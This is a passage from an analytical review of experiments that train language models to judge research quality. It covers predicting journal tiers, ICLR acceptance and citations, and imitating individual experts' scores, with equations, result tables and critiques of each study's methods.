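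Reinforcement learning lets the model reason in writing before it decides. The model makes several attempts at each item, and an attempt earns a reward r of 1 if its verdict matches the record and 0 if it doesn't. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the others on the same item:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

If two of eight attempts match the record, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The two successful attempts get an A of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training makes the first two more likely and the rest less likely by maximising

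J(θ) = (1/G) Σ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

G is the number of attempts, and ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model produces attempt i, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio close to 1. With ε at 0.2, for instance, raising a successful attempt's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the item.

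The experiments below use three kinds of record:

- written reviews, which contain reasons and usually scores;
- decisions, such as acceptance by a conference or a journal, which combine several people's opinions and give no reasons;
- later signals such as citations, which nobody had when the work was judged.

### Models trained on journal tiers

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on journals' decisions. They sorted 19 management journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited) and gave each article the tier of its journal. A language model condensed each article into a research pitch of 120 to 150 words that gave the question, theory, approach and claimed contribution but left out the results, the authors and the journal. The training set had 4,479 pitches. The test set had 120 others,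 30 from each tier, all from articles published after June 2025.

For comparison, 48 editors and editorial board members of leading management journals rated the same pitches, as did 174 junior researchers. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained | 58.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1, trained | 55.0% |
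| Majority vote of editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 11 untrained frontier models | 38.8% |
| Average editor or board member | 36.2% |
| Average junior researcher | 31.7% |
| Average of the 11 frontier models | 31.1% |

The standard error of each trained model's score is about 4.5 points, so the order of the trained models is only weak evidence of which is best, but their lead over the frontier models is far too large to be due to chance. The frontier models used the four labels badly. Six of the 11 never labelled a pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 87% of the pitches the same label.

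Gong and colleagues then trained three models separately on each of seven other fields and tested them on 200 pitches per field. The last column below shows how accurate one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was on the quarter of pitches where it was most confident.

| Field | Training pitches | Best trained model | Best untrained model | Most confident quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 85.5% | 33.5% | 98% |
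| Economics | 5,593 | 69.5% | 44.5% | 98% |
| Communication | 2,587 | 67.5% | 31.5% | 92% |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 65.5% | 31.9% | 94% |
| Management | 4,479 | 59.2% | 38.8% | 73% |
| Political science | 2,931 | 58.5% | 35.0% | 72% |
| Business and finance | 4,550 | 55.5% | 33.5% | 80% |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 86% |

Every trained model beat its untrained version in every field, by an average of 35 points. The amount of training data doesn't explain the differences between fields, since psychology had one of the smaller sets.

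Gong and colleagues propose acting on the model's verdict where it is confident and sending the other items to human reviewers. Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to the tier it chooses. On the tenth of pitches where each model was most confident, accuracy averaged 94.6% over the 24 combinations of model and field, though a tenth is only 12 pitches in management and 20 in each other field.

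This kind of triage looks less convincing in management, the field the human comparison comes from. Qwen3-4B, the most accurate model there, was right on 80% of the most confident quarter of its predictions and 68% of the most confident half. Its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 36 points on average, the worst of the 24 results. A funder would have to test the model on past proposals to find a safe cut-off, because a confidence score of 90% could be far from the model's actual accuracy.

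### Whether the trained models judge quality

Gong and colleagues measured how often a model, given a short pitch for an article, correctly identified the tier of the journal that published it. This is narrower than "scientific taste", their term for what the models learned. The label is the journal's tier, so a journal's best and worst articles get the same one. A model that recognised the journal from the article's subject would score well without assessing quality.

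The lists of journals suggest that the subject often does reveal the tier. In psychology, the limited tier includes *Ecopsychology*, *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* and the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*. The fair tier has journals on ageing and happiness, and the *Journal of Environmental Psychology* is in the strong tier. Psychology is also the field where the models did best. In sociology, the limited tier includes two tourism journals, which Gong and colleagues flagged as belonging to another field.

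The errors in economics fit this explanation. The best model in that field was right 97% of the time when it rated a pitch fair and 91% when it rated one limited. Those two tiers include journals on health, agriculture, culture and economic history. The model was right only 64% of the time when it rated a pitch exceptional and 48% when it rated one strong. The exceptional tier consists of five general journals that publish on many of the same subjects as the strong tier, so a pitch's subject is less useful for telling those two tiers apart.

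This objection applies less to management, because the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, *Personnel Psychology*, the *Journal of Organizational Behavior* and the *Journal of Business and Psychology* cover similar subjects but are in four different tiers. The models scored well above chance in management, though much lower than in psychology. A paper's subject could still help them, because the *Strategic Management Journal* is in the top tier and the bottom tier has no strategy journal.

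Framing is another possible clue. The instructions for writing the pitches were to keep the authors' terms and level of theoretical sophistication, and not to improve weak framing. Sophisticated framing may reflect a better idea, or only the house style of the journal that published the paper. Gong and colleagues describe the methods as removed, but one of their sample pitches mentions a two-by-two experiment and another a three-wave survey of employees and their partners.

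Gong and colleagues offer several replies. One is that the untrained models should have scored well if surface clues were enough, since they had probably seen plenty of text about journal rankings, but they scored near chance. However, an untrained model hasn't learned which clues go with which tier, and training could teach it that. Some untrained models also seem to have barely distinguished between pitches. Qwen3-4B scored exactly 25.0% in five of the eight fields, which is what a model gets by giving every pitch the same label.

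One of Gong and colleagues' side experiments supports the objection. They gave frontier models a prompt that named the journals or journal lists in each tier, and the models inferred from a pitch's topic and style what kind of journal would print it. The researchers left this prompt out of the main comparison because it leaked the venue. The prompt didn't close the gap with the trained models, but a model trained on thousands of labelled pitches could make the same inference without seeing a journal's name.

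They also cut the test pitches to 40–60 words, which removed much of the theory and method. The trained GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it wasn't relying mainly on elaborate framing. GPT-4.1-nano may have been relying mainly on it, since its score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The short versions still state the topic, so the test doesn't address the objection about subject matter.

Publication depends on execution, writing and luck as well as on the idea, so even a perfect judge of ideas would get some tiers wrong. Gong and colleagues argue that this handicaps every judge equally, but it probably handicaps trained models less. They can learn to use anything that correlates with a high tier, including things unrelated to quality, while the survey asked the editors to rate the quality of the idea.

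The editors had other disadvantages. Each rated only eight pitches, so each pitch received about three votes, and ties removed 31 of the 120 pitches from the majority vote. Editors also typically spent only about 15 minutes in total on their ratings. The junior panel's results suggest how much adding votes might help. With 21 ratings per pitch, its majority vote reached 40.8%, while random subsets the size of the expert panel averaged 36.1%. A similar gain would take the editors to about 46%, still well below the trained models.

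A more serious handicap is that nobody had shown the editors where the lines between tiers fell. Their agreement on the exact tier was close to zero (kappa of 0.047), but it was 0.307 on Krippendorff's alpha for ordered categories, which gives credit for near misses. They agreed somewhat on which pitches were better but drew the lines in different places, and those differences count as errors under exact match. The trained models could learn the lines from 4,479 examples.

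In one test, Gong and colleagues showed models 300 pairs of management pitches from different tiers and asked which pitch in each pair was better, so the models did not have to decide where the boundaries between tiers lay.

| Model | Four tiers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trained | 55.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 High | 31.0% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | near 25% | 76.0% |
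| Guessing | 25% | 50% |

The untrained models could already order the pitches quite well. Training improved GPT-4.1's ordering by about eight points, and much of its larger gain at sorting pitches into the four tiers must have come from learning how to use the labels. A funder choosing between proposals mainly needs the ordering, but the editors never took the pairwise test, so it is unknown whether the trained model would beat them at it.

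### Reviewers trained on conference records

ICLR's reviews are public on the website OpenReview, which makes them a convenient source of training data. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the models trained on such reviews. For example, OpenReviewer is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 79,000 expert reviews. The usual aim is to avoid the bland and overly positive reviews that models write without this training.

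Training a model to write better reviews doesn't guarantee better verdicts. *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on 234 papers with human reviews. Most of the reward came from nine scores for how well a review covered matters such as methods, criticism and suggestions, and no part of the reward compared the model's verdict with the reviewers'. During training, the criticism score tended to fall as praise and several other scores rose.

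In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models on decisions instead. They took about 25,000 ICLR submissions, half of them accepted, and removed names, acknowledgements and other signs of the authors or the outcome. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to answer with a single word, "Accept" or "Reject". One version takes the paper's text as input and another takes images of its pages. They tested the models on papers from 2025 and 2026, half of them accepted. In the table, AUC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one.

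| Judge | Learned from | Accuracy | AUC | Correlation with reviewers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer, page images | Decisions | 68.3% | 0.736 | 0.48 |
| PaperScorer, text | Decisions | 66.0% | 0.721 | 0.47 |
| DeepReview-14B | Written reviews | 64.9% | 0.667 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, page images | No records | 65.6% | 0.672 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5, text | No records | 64.4% | 0.681 | 0.37 |
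| Claude Sonnet 4.6, as an agent | No records | 61.2% | 0.711 | 0.44 |

Although its training included no ratings, PaperScorer followed the reviewers' ratings more closely than DeepReview did. This suggests that a funder with records of decisions but no written reasons could still usefully train a model on them. However, the difference may not be due to the kind of record used, because DeepReview's training data stopped at ICLR 2024 and the systems differ in other ways.

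Training has a modest advantage over prompting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked papers almost as well as PaperScorer but accepted only 27% of them, which lowered its accuracy on a test where half had been accepted. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also found an AUC of 0.71 for Sonnet 4.6, on 504 papers from ICLR 2026. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), prompted reviewers approached 70% accuracy and did better than two small trained models, though a different mix of accepted and rejected papers can shift accuracy by several points.

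Konan and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would score about 80% on their test. They assume each paper has its own probability p of acceptance, so two committees disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). They choose a distribution of p that reproduces the rates of acceptance and disagreement in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The estimate is rough and also assumes that ICLR's decisions are as noisy as NeurIPS's.

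A much simpler model gets a good part of the way to that limit. It reached 61.1% using only measurements such as the paper's length, vocabulary richness and references to figures. That is 11 points above chance, compared with 18 for the best version of PaperScorer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, built a similar model from word frequencies and counts of things like figures and citations. Its AUC was 0.700, against 0.720 for a small text version of PaperScorer, and the two ranked papers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

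Yang and Wang then had a language model rewrite single paragraphs to sound more convincing without changing the facts. Across 3,321 rewrites from 198 papers, the simple model and PaperScorer showed no detectable agreement about which rewrites were better. Rounding errors had obscured the small changes in PaperScorer's scores, but agreement stayed near zero when Yang and Wang repeated the scoring at higher precision. Choosing the rewrite that PaperScorer scored highest out of five, rather than one at random, raised its score by an average of less than two points out of 100. It is reassuring that more convincing wording made so little difference. The test also shows that two judges can rank papers similarly while responding to different features of them.

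PaperScorer is most accurate on papers that reviewers rated very low or very high, and close to chance on those rated in between. At ICLR's real acceptance rate, which is nearer 30% than 50%, it is right 82% of the time when it rejects a paper and 47% of the time when it accepts one. A conference could use it to find papers that are probably weak, but not to decide which borderline papers to accept.

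### Judges trained on citations

Citations come from a whole field over several years, so they don't depend on which three reviewers happened to read a paper. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to pick the more cited of two papers from their titles, abstracts and dates. They built 720,341 pairs, each matching papers from the same field and period with clearly different citation counts. In testing, they showed the model each pair in both orders and counted its answer as correct only if it chose the right paper both times, so guessing would score 25%.

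The best trained model, based on Qwen3-30B, scored 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without any training on citations. The 1.1-point difference is about as large as the standard error of either score. Training brought a small model to about the same score as a large one, but the experiment doesn't show that citation records contain anything the large model lacked.

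Accuracy also rose on other tests. On papers from 2025, after the training period, it rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. On picking which of two ICLR submissions had the higher review score, it rose from 76.8% to 88.5%, although the model had never trained on reviews. PaperScorer ranks an accepted paper above a rejected one only 74% of the time, so the ICLR pairs in this test were probably much further apart in quality than PaperScorer's pairs.

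Tong and colleagues also tested whether their model had learned only which topics and people attract citations. Training still added between 8 and 12 points on pairs linked to the same professor and on pairs with closely matched topics, so the model had learned more than that. Gong and colleagues ran no test with matched topics in their journal-tier study, so a similar explanation remains possible there. Such a test would be the most useful addition to their study.

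Citations may still not measure what a panel cares about. In a sample answer, the trained model predicts popularity by considering publication dates, "citation momentum" and how long interest in the subject will last. Gong and colleagues object that citations build up over years, partly because of a journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and that nobody has them when deciding on a paper. Tong and colleagues concede that some important papers get few citations at first. A funder that wants influential research might accept these limitations, but one that wants to fund sound work on neglected problems should not.

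### Direct training and trained reasoning

In two of these studies, reinforcement learning did much worse than plain fine-tuning on the same kind of record. In the management study, models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before choosing a tier reached 40.3%, compared with 55.0–59.2% for models fine-tuned to choose one directly. On ICLR papers, PaperScorer's reasoning versions reached 55–56%, compared with 66–68% for its plainly fine-tuned versions.

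Gong and colleagues think the judgement is tacit, meaning that experts can recognise good work but can't break down how they do it into steps. Training a model to reason towards a verdict may therefore hinder it. They point out that GPT-5.5 did no better with extended reasoning (31.2%) than without it (32.3%) on 1,520 pitches from all eight fields.

A more ordinary explanation is that GRPO had too few rejections to learn from. Before training, PaperScorer's text model accepted 99% of papers. If such a model judges a paper eight times independently, all eight outputs will be "Accept" about 92% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from that paper. After reinforcement learning, the model still accepted 93%. Direct training doesn't have this problem, because the loss falls whenever the probability of "Reject" on a rejected paper rises, even if the model would almost never have produced that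 output. Konan and colleagues themselves blame the reward, which is a single noisy bit at the end of a long chain of reasoning.

The management experiment used a different reward, which gave 1 for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one if the reasoning and the answer agreed. With four equally common tiers, always answering "strong" would earn 0.40 on average, and always answering "exceptional" would earn 0.325. An unsure model therefore did best by choosing a middle tier, but the test gave no credit for a neighbouring tier.

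The citation judges improved steadily with reinforcement learning, which suggests that models can learn to make this kind of judgement by reasoning. Choosing between two papers gives reinforcement learning a useful mix of right and wrong attempts from the start, and Tong and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of pairs. They didn't try direct fine-tuning on the same pairs, which might have worked even better.

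### Training compared with prompting

None of these experiments compares a trained model with an untrained one given a good prompt that includes past verdicts. Gong and colleagues gave the untrained models no examples, arguing that examples would introduce noise from execution, writing and the choice of reviewers, but the 4,479 training pitches carry the same noise. Examples made Fanar, which had been too lenient, stricter in judging human-rights answers, so even a few dozen labelled pitches in the prompt might have stopped the frontier models from ignoring whole tiers.

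Training needs far more data than the other methods. MemAlign learned from 50 items or fewer, while the smallest training set in the journal study had 2,094 pitches. When Konan and colleagues trained on papers from many conferences, using 3.4 times as many papers raised accuracy from 71.5% to 77.5%, while model size made little difference.

A panel could turn 200 scored proposals into 19,900 pairs, but a model trained on them would still learn little about subjects the proposals don't cover. The panel could also add other panels' records, but the model would then learn a pooled standard that differs slightly from the panel's own. The experiments described below model single experts, for whom even fewer records exist.

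Most of these models were cheap to train and use. Training Qwen3-4B took about an hour on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and training GPT-4.1-nano cost about $10. Judging 100 pitches costs a tenth of a cent with the trained Qwen3-4B, but would cost more than $10 with a frontier reasoning model queried eight times per pitch. The reasoning models in management took much longer to train, up to a week on eight A100s.

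Correcting a trained model is harder than correcting a prompt. A panel can delete an unfair rule from written guidance, but to change a fine-tuned model it has to find the records that caused the fault, which may be difficult, before it can do the easier work of altering them and retraining the model.

A change in the acceptance rate is easier to correct for. Konan and colleagues add log(π / (1 − π)) to the log-odds of acceptance, where π is the real acceptance rate. If a model trained on equal numbers of acceptances and rejections gives a proposal a 60% chance of acceptance, and the panel funds 10% of proposals, the corrected chance is 14%.

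When the standard changes, models have to be retrained on new data. A management model trained on articles from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. The older-data model rated about 50% more pitches exceptional than it should have, although its smaller training set may also have contributed to its weaker results. PaperScorer also did poorly on 2026 papers when its training data ended in 2025, and Konan and colleagues expect to retrain it for each new conference.

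Trained judges also lose much of their advantage outside the field they were trained on. The four models trained on management averaged between 32.4% and 37.9% in the other seven social sciences, and two of them scored exactly at chance in public administration. In those seven fields, models trained on the field being tested reached 65.3%, and frontier models without this training scored about 32%. PaperScorer's image version scored 68.3% on ICLR papers when it was trained on ICLR, and 60.7% when it was trained on a larger set from other sources and conferences.

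The citation judges transferred better to other fields. Training the larger Qwen3 model on computer science alone raised its accuracy by 9 points in computer science, 7 in physics, 3 in mathematics and 7 in the remaining fields. A funder starting a programme in a new field would have no past decisions there to train on. Until the funder has built up a record, a prompted frontier model will probably work about as well as a trained one, unless a citation judge suits the funder's aims.

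## Experiments that imitate individual experts

A model that learns a pooled standard from everyone's reviews can give the top rank to a proposal that no panel member would have put first. Modelling each expert separately avoids this. A funder could use the separate models to predict which member will object to a proposal, or how an absent member would have scored it. The separate models would also preserve a lone dissenting opinion.

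The drawback is that each model has far less to learn from. If ten members wrote the panel's 200 past reviews, each wrote about 20. In *Optimizing Alignment with Less*, Seraj, Mohajeri and colleagues (2024) used 2,000 to 2,400 judgements to train an 8-billion-parameter model to copy one judge, GPT-4, which can produce thousands of judgements on demand. The correlation between the model's scores and GPT-4's rose from 0.31 to 0.63 on mathematical reasoning, and from 0.29 to 0.43 on the truthfulness of answers. A panel member who reviews 20 proposals a year would take a century to supply as much data, though newer models may need less.

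Describing the expert to the model requires no past reviews, but it hasn't worked well. Before their experiment with tutoring codebooks, He and colleagues gave models the experts' writing and doctoral dissertations and asked them to predict the labels each expert would choose. The labels barely differed from one simulated expert to another. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports a similar attempt with profiles of six security experts. The simulated answers had little or no similarity to the real ones. The studies below therefore use the experts' own verdicts.

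### Nine experts and a small model

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to try to reproduce the scores of nine experts, three in language technology and six in the IT industry. The experts had scored AI-written business proposals, each based on a patent, on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need validity, market size and competitive advantage. For each expert, the researchers used a few scores for learning and the rest for testing. They tested the model with instructions only, with examples in the prompt, after fine-tuning, and after model editing.

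Model editing calculates a one-off change to some of a model's weights so that a particular input produces a particular output. Researchers developed it to update facts, such as who holds an office. A layer of the model multiplies an input vector k by a matrix of weights W. An edit is a change Δ that satisfies two conditions:

(W + Δ)k₁ = v₁ and Δk₀ = 0

Here k₁ is the input whose output should change, v₁ is the output that leads to the right answer, and k₀ is any input whose output should stay the same. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and all the protected inputs have the form (x, 0). Changing only the weight on the second number can't affect their outputs. If k₁ is (1, 2) and its output must rise by 1, that weight must rise by 0.5. Lin and colleagues used an editing method called AlphaEdit, which builds in the second condition, and treated an expert's way of scoring as the knowledge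 to insert.

The table shows how often the model gave exactly the same score as the expert.

| Expert | Instructions only | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 42% | 34% | 34% |
| B | 23% | 44% | 44% | 32% |
| C | 2% | 11% | 29% | 23% |
| D | 9% | 30% | 46% | 20% |
| E | 18% | 23% | 22% | 23% |
| F | 15% | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| G | 15% | 19% | 31% | 32% |
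| H | 14% | 30% | 33% | 34% |
| I | 14% | 22% | 34% | 39% |
| Average | 16% | 27% | 33% | 29% |

These figures are low even for a hard task. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) includes a scoring guide for proposals from the same competition, with four or five levels on each dimension. Random guessing would therefore match 20–25% of scores, and always giving an expert's most common score would match at least as many. With instructions only, the model did worse than guessing and missed by two or more levels 54% of the time. It was probably using the scale wrongly, and much of the later gain may have come from correcting that. The study doesn't report how many scores would match if a model always gave each expert's most common score, so we can't tell how much the trained models learned about the proposals.

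The percentages also suggest that the researchers didn't test all four methods on the same items. Expert C's 2.33% with instructions only fits 1 correct score out of 43, and the 23.26% after editing fits 10 out of 43. But the 10.91% with examples and the 29.09% after fine-tuning fit 6 and 16 out of 55. The figures for experts H and I show the same pattern, with 90 and 119 items for H and 70 and 98 for I. If expert C's larger set was the smaller one plus 12 other items, those 12 could account for all five extra correct scores that the examples seemed to produce. Comparing editing against instructions only, or fine-tuning against examples, is therefore safer than comparing fine-tuning against editing.

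Fine-tuning's lead over editing is doubtful for other reasons too. Editing scored higher for five of the nine experts, and the average difference of about four points falls to one without expert D. However, the 29% for editing may be too high. When Lin and colleagues applied the same number of edits for every expert, the best average was 25.4%, after six edits. They may have reported each expert's best result, which would explain the 29% but partly reflects luck.

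### What the nine-expert study found about examples and criteria

A single edit raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%, but the average gain ranged from 2.5 to 8.0 points depending on which of ten candidates was used as the example. The same example could help with one expert and do little for another, which makes it hard to choose a few good examples for a whole panel.

Accuracy varied even more between dimensions than between methods:

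| Dimension | Before editing | Best average after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 18% | 45% |
| Market size | 20% | 41% |
| Specificity | 30% | 38% |
| Competitive advantage | 12% | 13% |
| Need validity | 4% | 9% |
| Innovativeness | 1% | 7% |

Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can judge the first three dimensions from the proposal's text, while the others require outside knowledge or depend on personal values. But market size surely requires outside knowledge too. Missing knowledge also can't explain why the model matched 7% of innovativeness scores when guessing would have matched about 20%. The model must have consistently chosen levels that the experts rarely used. Van den Burg and colleagues tested a label map, which translates a model's scores into the ones people usually give. Such a map might have corrected this problem with a few past scores from each expert.

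The experts had also filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each dimension, and their reasons for scoring several example proposals. The editing results above used only their background. Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, including a 13-point drop for expert G. When the reasons were added too, accuracy was still lower than with background alone for seven experts, and average accuracy was about five points lower.

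Lin and colleagues think experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words. They also point out that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may be rationalisations. The editing method is another possible cause, because it was designed to insert short facts rather than a page of criteria. The study didn't put the criteria in the prompt, although written rules in the prompt have helped in some of the other experiments.

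### Experts who change their minds

About three months after the original scoring, Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores this covers. The percentages would fit as few as eight scores, with three unchanged. With so few, the true rate of unchanged scores could be very different.

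If experts really are this changeable, no model can match them reliably, though a model could match an expert's scores more often than the expert's own repeated scores match each other. Suppose an expert would give a proposal a 3 half the time, a 2 a quarter of the time and a 4 a quarter of the time. Two separate scores from this expert would match 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5% of the time, while a model that always answered 3 would match the expert 50% of the time.

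However, experts' changes of mind don't explain most of the model's errors. No expert moved by more than one point, but the edited model still missed by two or more points in 42% of cases.

### One expert's scores compared with other experts'

Hirota and colleagues tested more directly whether a model needs the target expert's own scores. They collected about 3,100 scores for 307 product ideas and gave each model judge up to nine examples scored on the same dimension, either by the expert whose score it had to predict or by other experts in the field. None of the example ideas was based on the same patent as the idea being judged.

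In the table, alpha is Krippendorff's alpha between GPT-5 mini's scores and the expert's. The overlap columns come from the main experiment with Qwen3 models and show the percentage of ideas in the expert's top half that were also in the model's top half, which would be about 50% by chance.

| Dimension | Alpha, others' examples | Alpha, own examples | Overlap, others' examples | Overlap, own examples |
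|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.08 | 0.08 | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | −0.04 | −0.01 | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 0.24 | 0.23 | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | −0.03 | −0.12 | 66% | 64% |
| Need validity | 0.19 | 0.40 | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 0.05 | 0.26 | 49% | 67% |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.14 | 58% | 62% |

An expert's own examples helped on average, but alpha remained low and the gain was uneven. For need validity, they doubled alpha but raised the overlap by only one point. The overlap doesn't depend on how strictly the expert and the model score, so on this dimension the examples may mostly have taught the model to match the expert's strictness.

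In one clear example from the study, an expert gave an idea about customising medical-records software a 2 for innovativeness. The judge given the expert's own examples also gave it a 2, while the judge given other experts' examples gave it a 4. The two judges described the idea similarly but disagreed about how novel it had to be for a high score. A funder could fix a disagreement like that with arithmetic, without needing a separate model of the expert.

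For innovativeness, other experts' examples worked at least as well as the imitated expert's own. The experts agreed more on innovativeness than on most other dimensions in at least two of the three fields, with alphas of 0.33 and 0.46. When experts share a standard, a model loses little by learning from all of them and has many more examples to choose from.

### Seven quantum researchers

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, avoided the problem of strictness by asking researchers to choose between two proposals. They made the proposals from published papers by rewriting the results as aims. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs and stated their confidence in each choice. The system learned from 15 of each researcher's comparisons and then predicted the other ten.

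A language model first scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for every researcher. A preference function then compares proposals A and B:

U = w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆ + Σ αᵣ(aᵣ(A) − aᵣ(B))

Each x is proposal A's score on a criterion minus proposal B's, and w is the weight the researcher gives that criterion. The last term adds conditional rules, where aᵣ(A) is how far rule r applies to A and αᵣ is how much the rule counts. The function predicts that the researcher will choose A if U is positive.

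Suppose proposal A scores 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, proposal B scores 2 for novelty and 3 for generality, and they tie on everything else. For a researcher with weights of 1.0 for novelty and 0.4 for generality, U is 1.0 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, so the prediction is A. For a colleague with weights of 0.5 and 0.6, U is −0.7, so the prediction is B. If the first researcher also gives a weight of 0.5 to accounting for hidden computing costs, which only B does, U falls to −0.3 and the prediction changes to B.

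Fifteen choices are very little data to estimate six weights and some rules from, so the system starts from a pooled standard and uses the researcher's choices to adjust its weights. It then looks for rules that would explain the remaining errors. It keeps a rule only if the rule applies to at least five of the 15 comparisons and, on comparisons left out of the fitting, corrects at least one prediction without making any correct prediction wrong.

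### How later evidence enters the training

Fan and colleagues built the pooled standard with the help of evidence that nobody has when judging a proposal, such as the finished paper's results and its later citations. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model scores proposals, or chooses between two, using only the proposals and earlier literature.
2. The system compares its answers with reference answers that took the later evidence into account.
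3. A second model, which can see the later evidence, works out why the first one went wrong. It then revises the scoring guide, adds a rule, or stores a short lesson for similar cases.
4. The system rejects any revision that gives away what happened later, and keeps the others only if they improve results on different proposals.

For example, the first model kept giving top marks for novelty to new combinations of known methods. The revised guide reserves the top mark for a basic component or formulation that earlier work lacks. A model can apply that rule without knowing how the research turned out.

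The later evidence seems to have helped the model reproduce the reference choices. With GPT-5.4-mini, agreement was 0.567 without the procedure, 0.533 when the second model had to revise the guide without later evidence, and 0.667 when it had that evidence. These scores are consistent with a test of 30 pairs, so the gain from 0.533 to 0.667 may amount to only four more pairs in agreement.

The reference choices were a majority vote of three language models, so they do not summarize what quantum researchers prefer, although Fan and colleagues compare them with researchers' choices.

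### How much personalisation added

As in the citation tests of Tong and colleagues, the system had to choose correctly with the pair in both orders. Choices that the researcher was more confident about counted for more, so a choice made with 90% confidence had four times the weight of one made with 60%. These are the scores with GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, except for FSPO, which fine-tunes a much smaller model:

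| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| The 15 comparisons placed in the prompt | 0.479 |
| A written profile based on the 15 comparisons | 0.481 |
| FSPO, the best rival method | 0.642 |
| Pooled standard alone | 0.680 |
| Pooled standard with personal weights | 0.679 |
| Pooled standard with personal weights and rules | 0.693 |
| Personal weights and rules, with a random starting standard and the original scoring guide | 0.670 |

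Personalisation raised the score by 0.013 over the pooled standard, or about one of the 70 test pairs, and each score has a standard error of at least 0.05. Nearly all of the lead over prompting therefore came from the pooled standard and the preference function, neither of which requires information about the researcher.

Some of that lead also comes from the scoring method. Swapping the two proposals reverses the sign of U, so the function makes the same choice in both orders. A prompted model can choose differently when the order changes, and it then loses the point. Choosing at random would score about 0.5 for the function, but 0.25 for a model that made a new random choice for each order. The lead over prompting depends on the model. With Claude Opus 5, a written profile scored 0.634 and the full method 0.664, a difference of about two pairs.

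In the bottom row of the table, where the weights started out random, the researchers' 15 choices brought the score to 0.670, almost as high as the pooled standard. Personal choices may therefore carry useful information that largely duplicates what the pooled standard already contains. They should add more when the starting point is weaker, and with GPT-5.4-mini they raised the score from 0.538 to 0.613, or by about five pairs. That score rose erratically, reaching 0.648 after 13 comparisons and dropping to 0.599 after the 14th.

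Fan and colleagues also tested 100 simulated researchers. For the 50 based on the publication histories of real researchers, personalisation raised the score from 0.537 to 0.588. For the other 50, whose preferences came from artificially varied weights, the score barely changed, from 0.592 to 0.593. In the first group, replacing the pooled standard with one of the citation-trained judges of Tong and colleagues raised the personalised score to 0.644, while a general-purpose judge gave 0.583.

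Averages can hide cases where personalisation matters. Two of the researchers compared the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five. The pooled standard predicted four of one researcher's choices and seven of the other's. Personalisation changed these figures to eight and six, raising the total from 11 to 14 out of 20. That is still below the 15 that an ideal shared standard could reach by matching both researchers on the five agreed pairs and one of them on each disputed pair.

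The pooled standard may also have had an unusual advantage in this study. The proposals came from published papers, some of them well known in the field, so the researchers may have recognised the work and known how it turned out. If so, their choices reflected some of the same later evidence that had shaped the pooled standard. A funder's panel can't know how its proposals will turn out, so the pooled standard might predict the panel's choices less well.

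Fan and colleagues also used the system to rank proposals for 20 researchers in several fields, and compared its selections with those of a model that had the researcher's history in its prompt. When the two selected different proposals and one got more attention than the other, the system's choice got more attention 68% of the time. The trial didn't test the pooled standard alone, so it doesn't show how much of this result came from personalisation.

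### Predicting the spread of opinion

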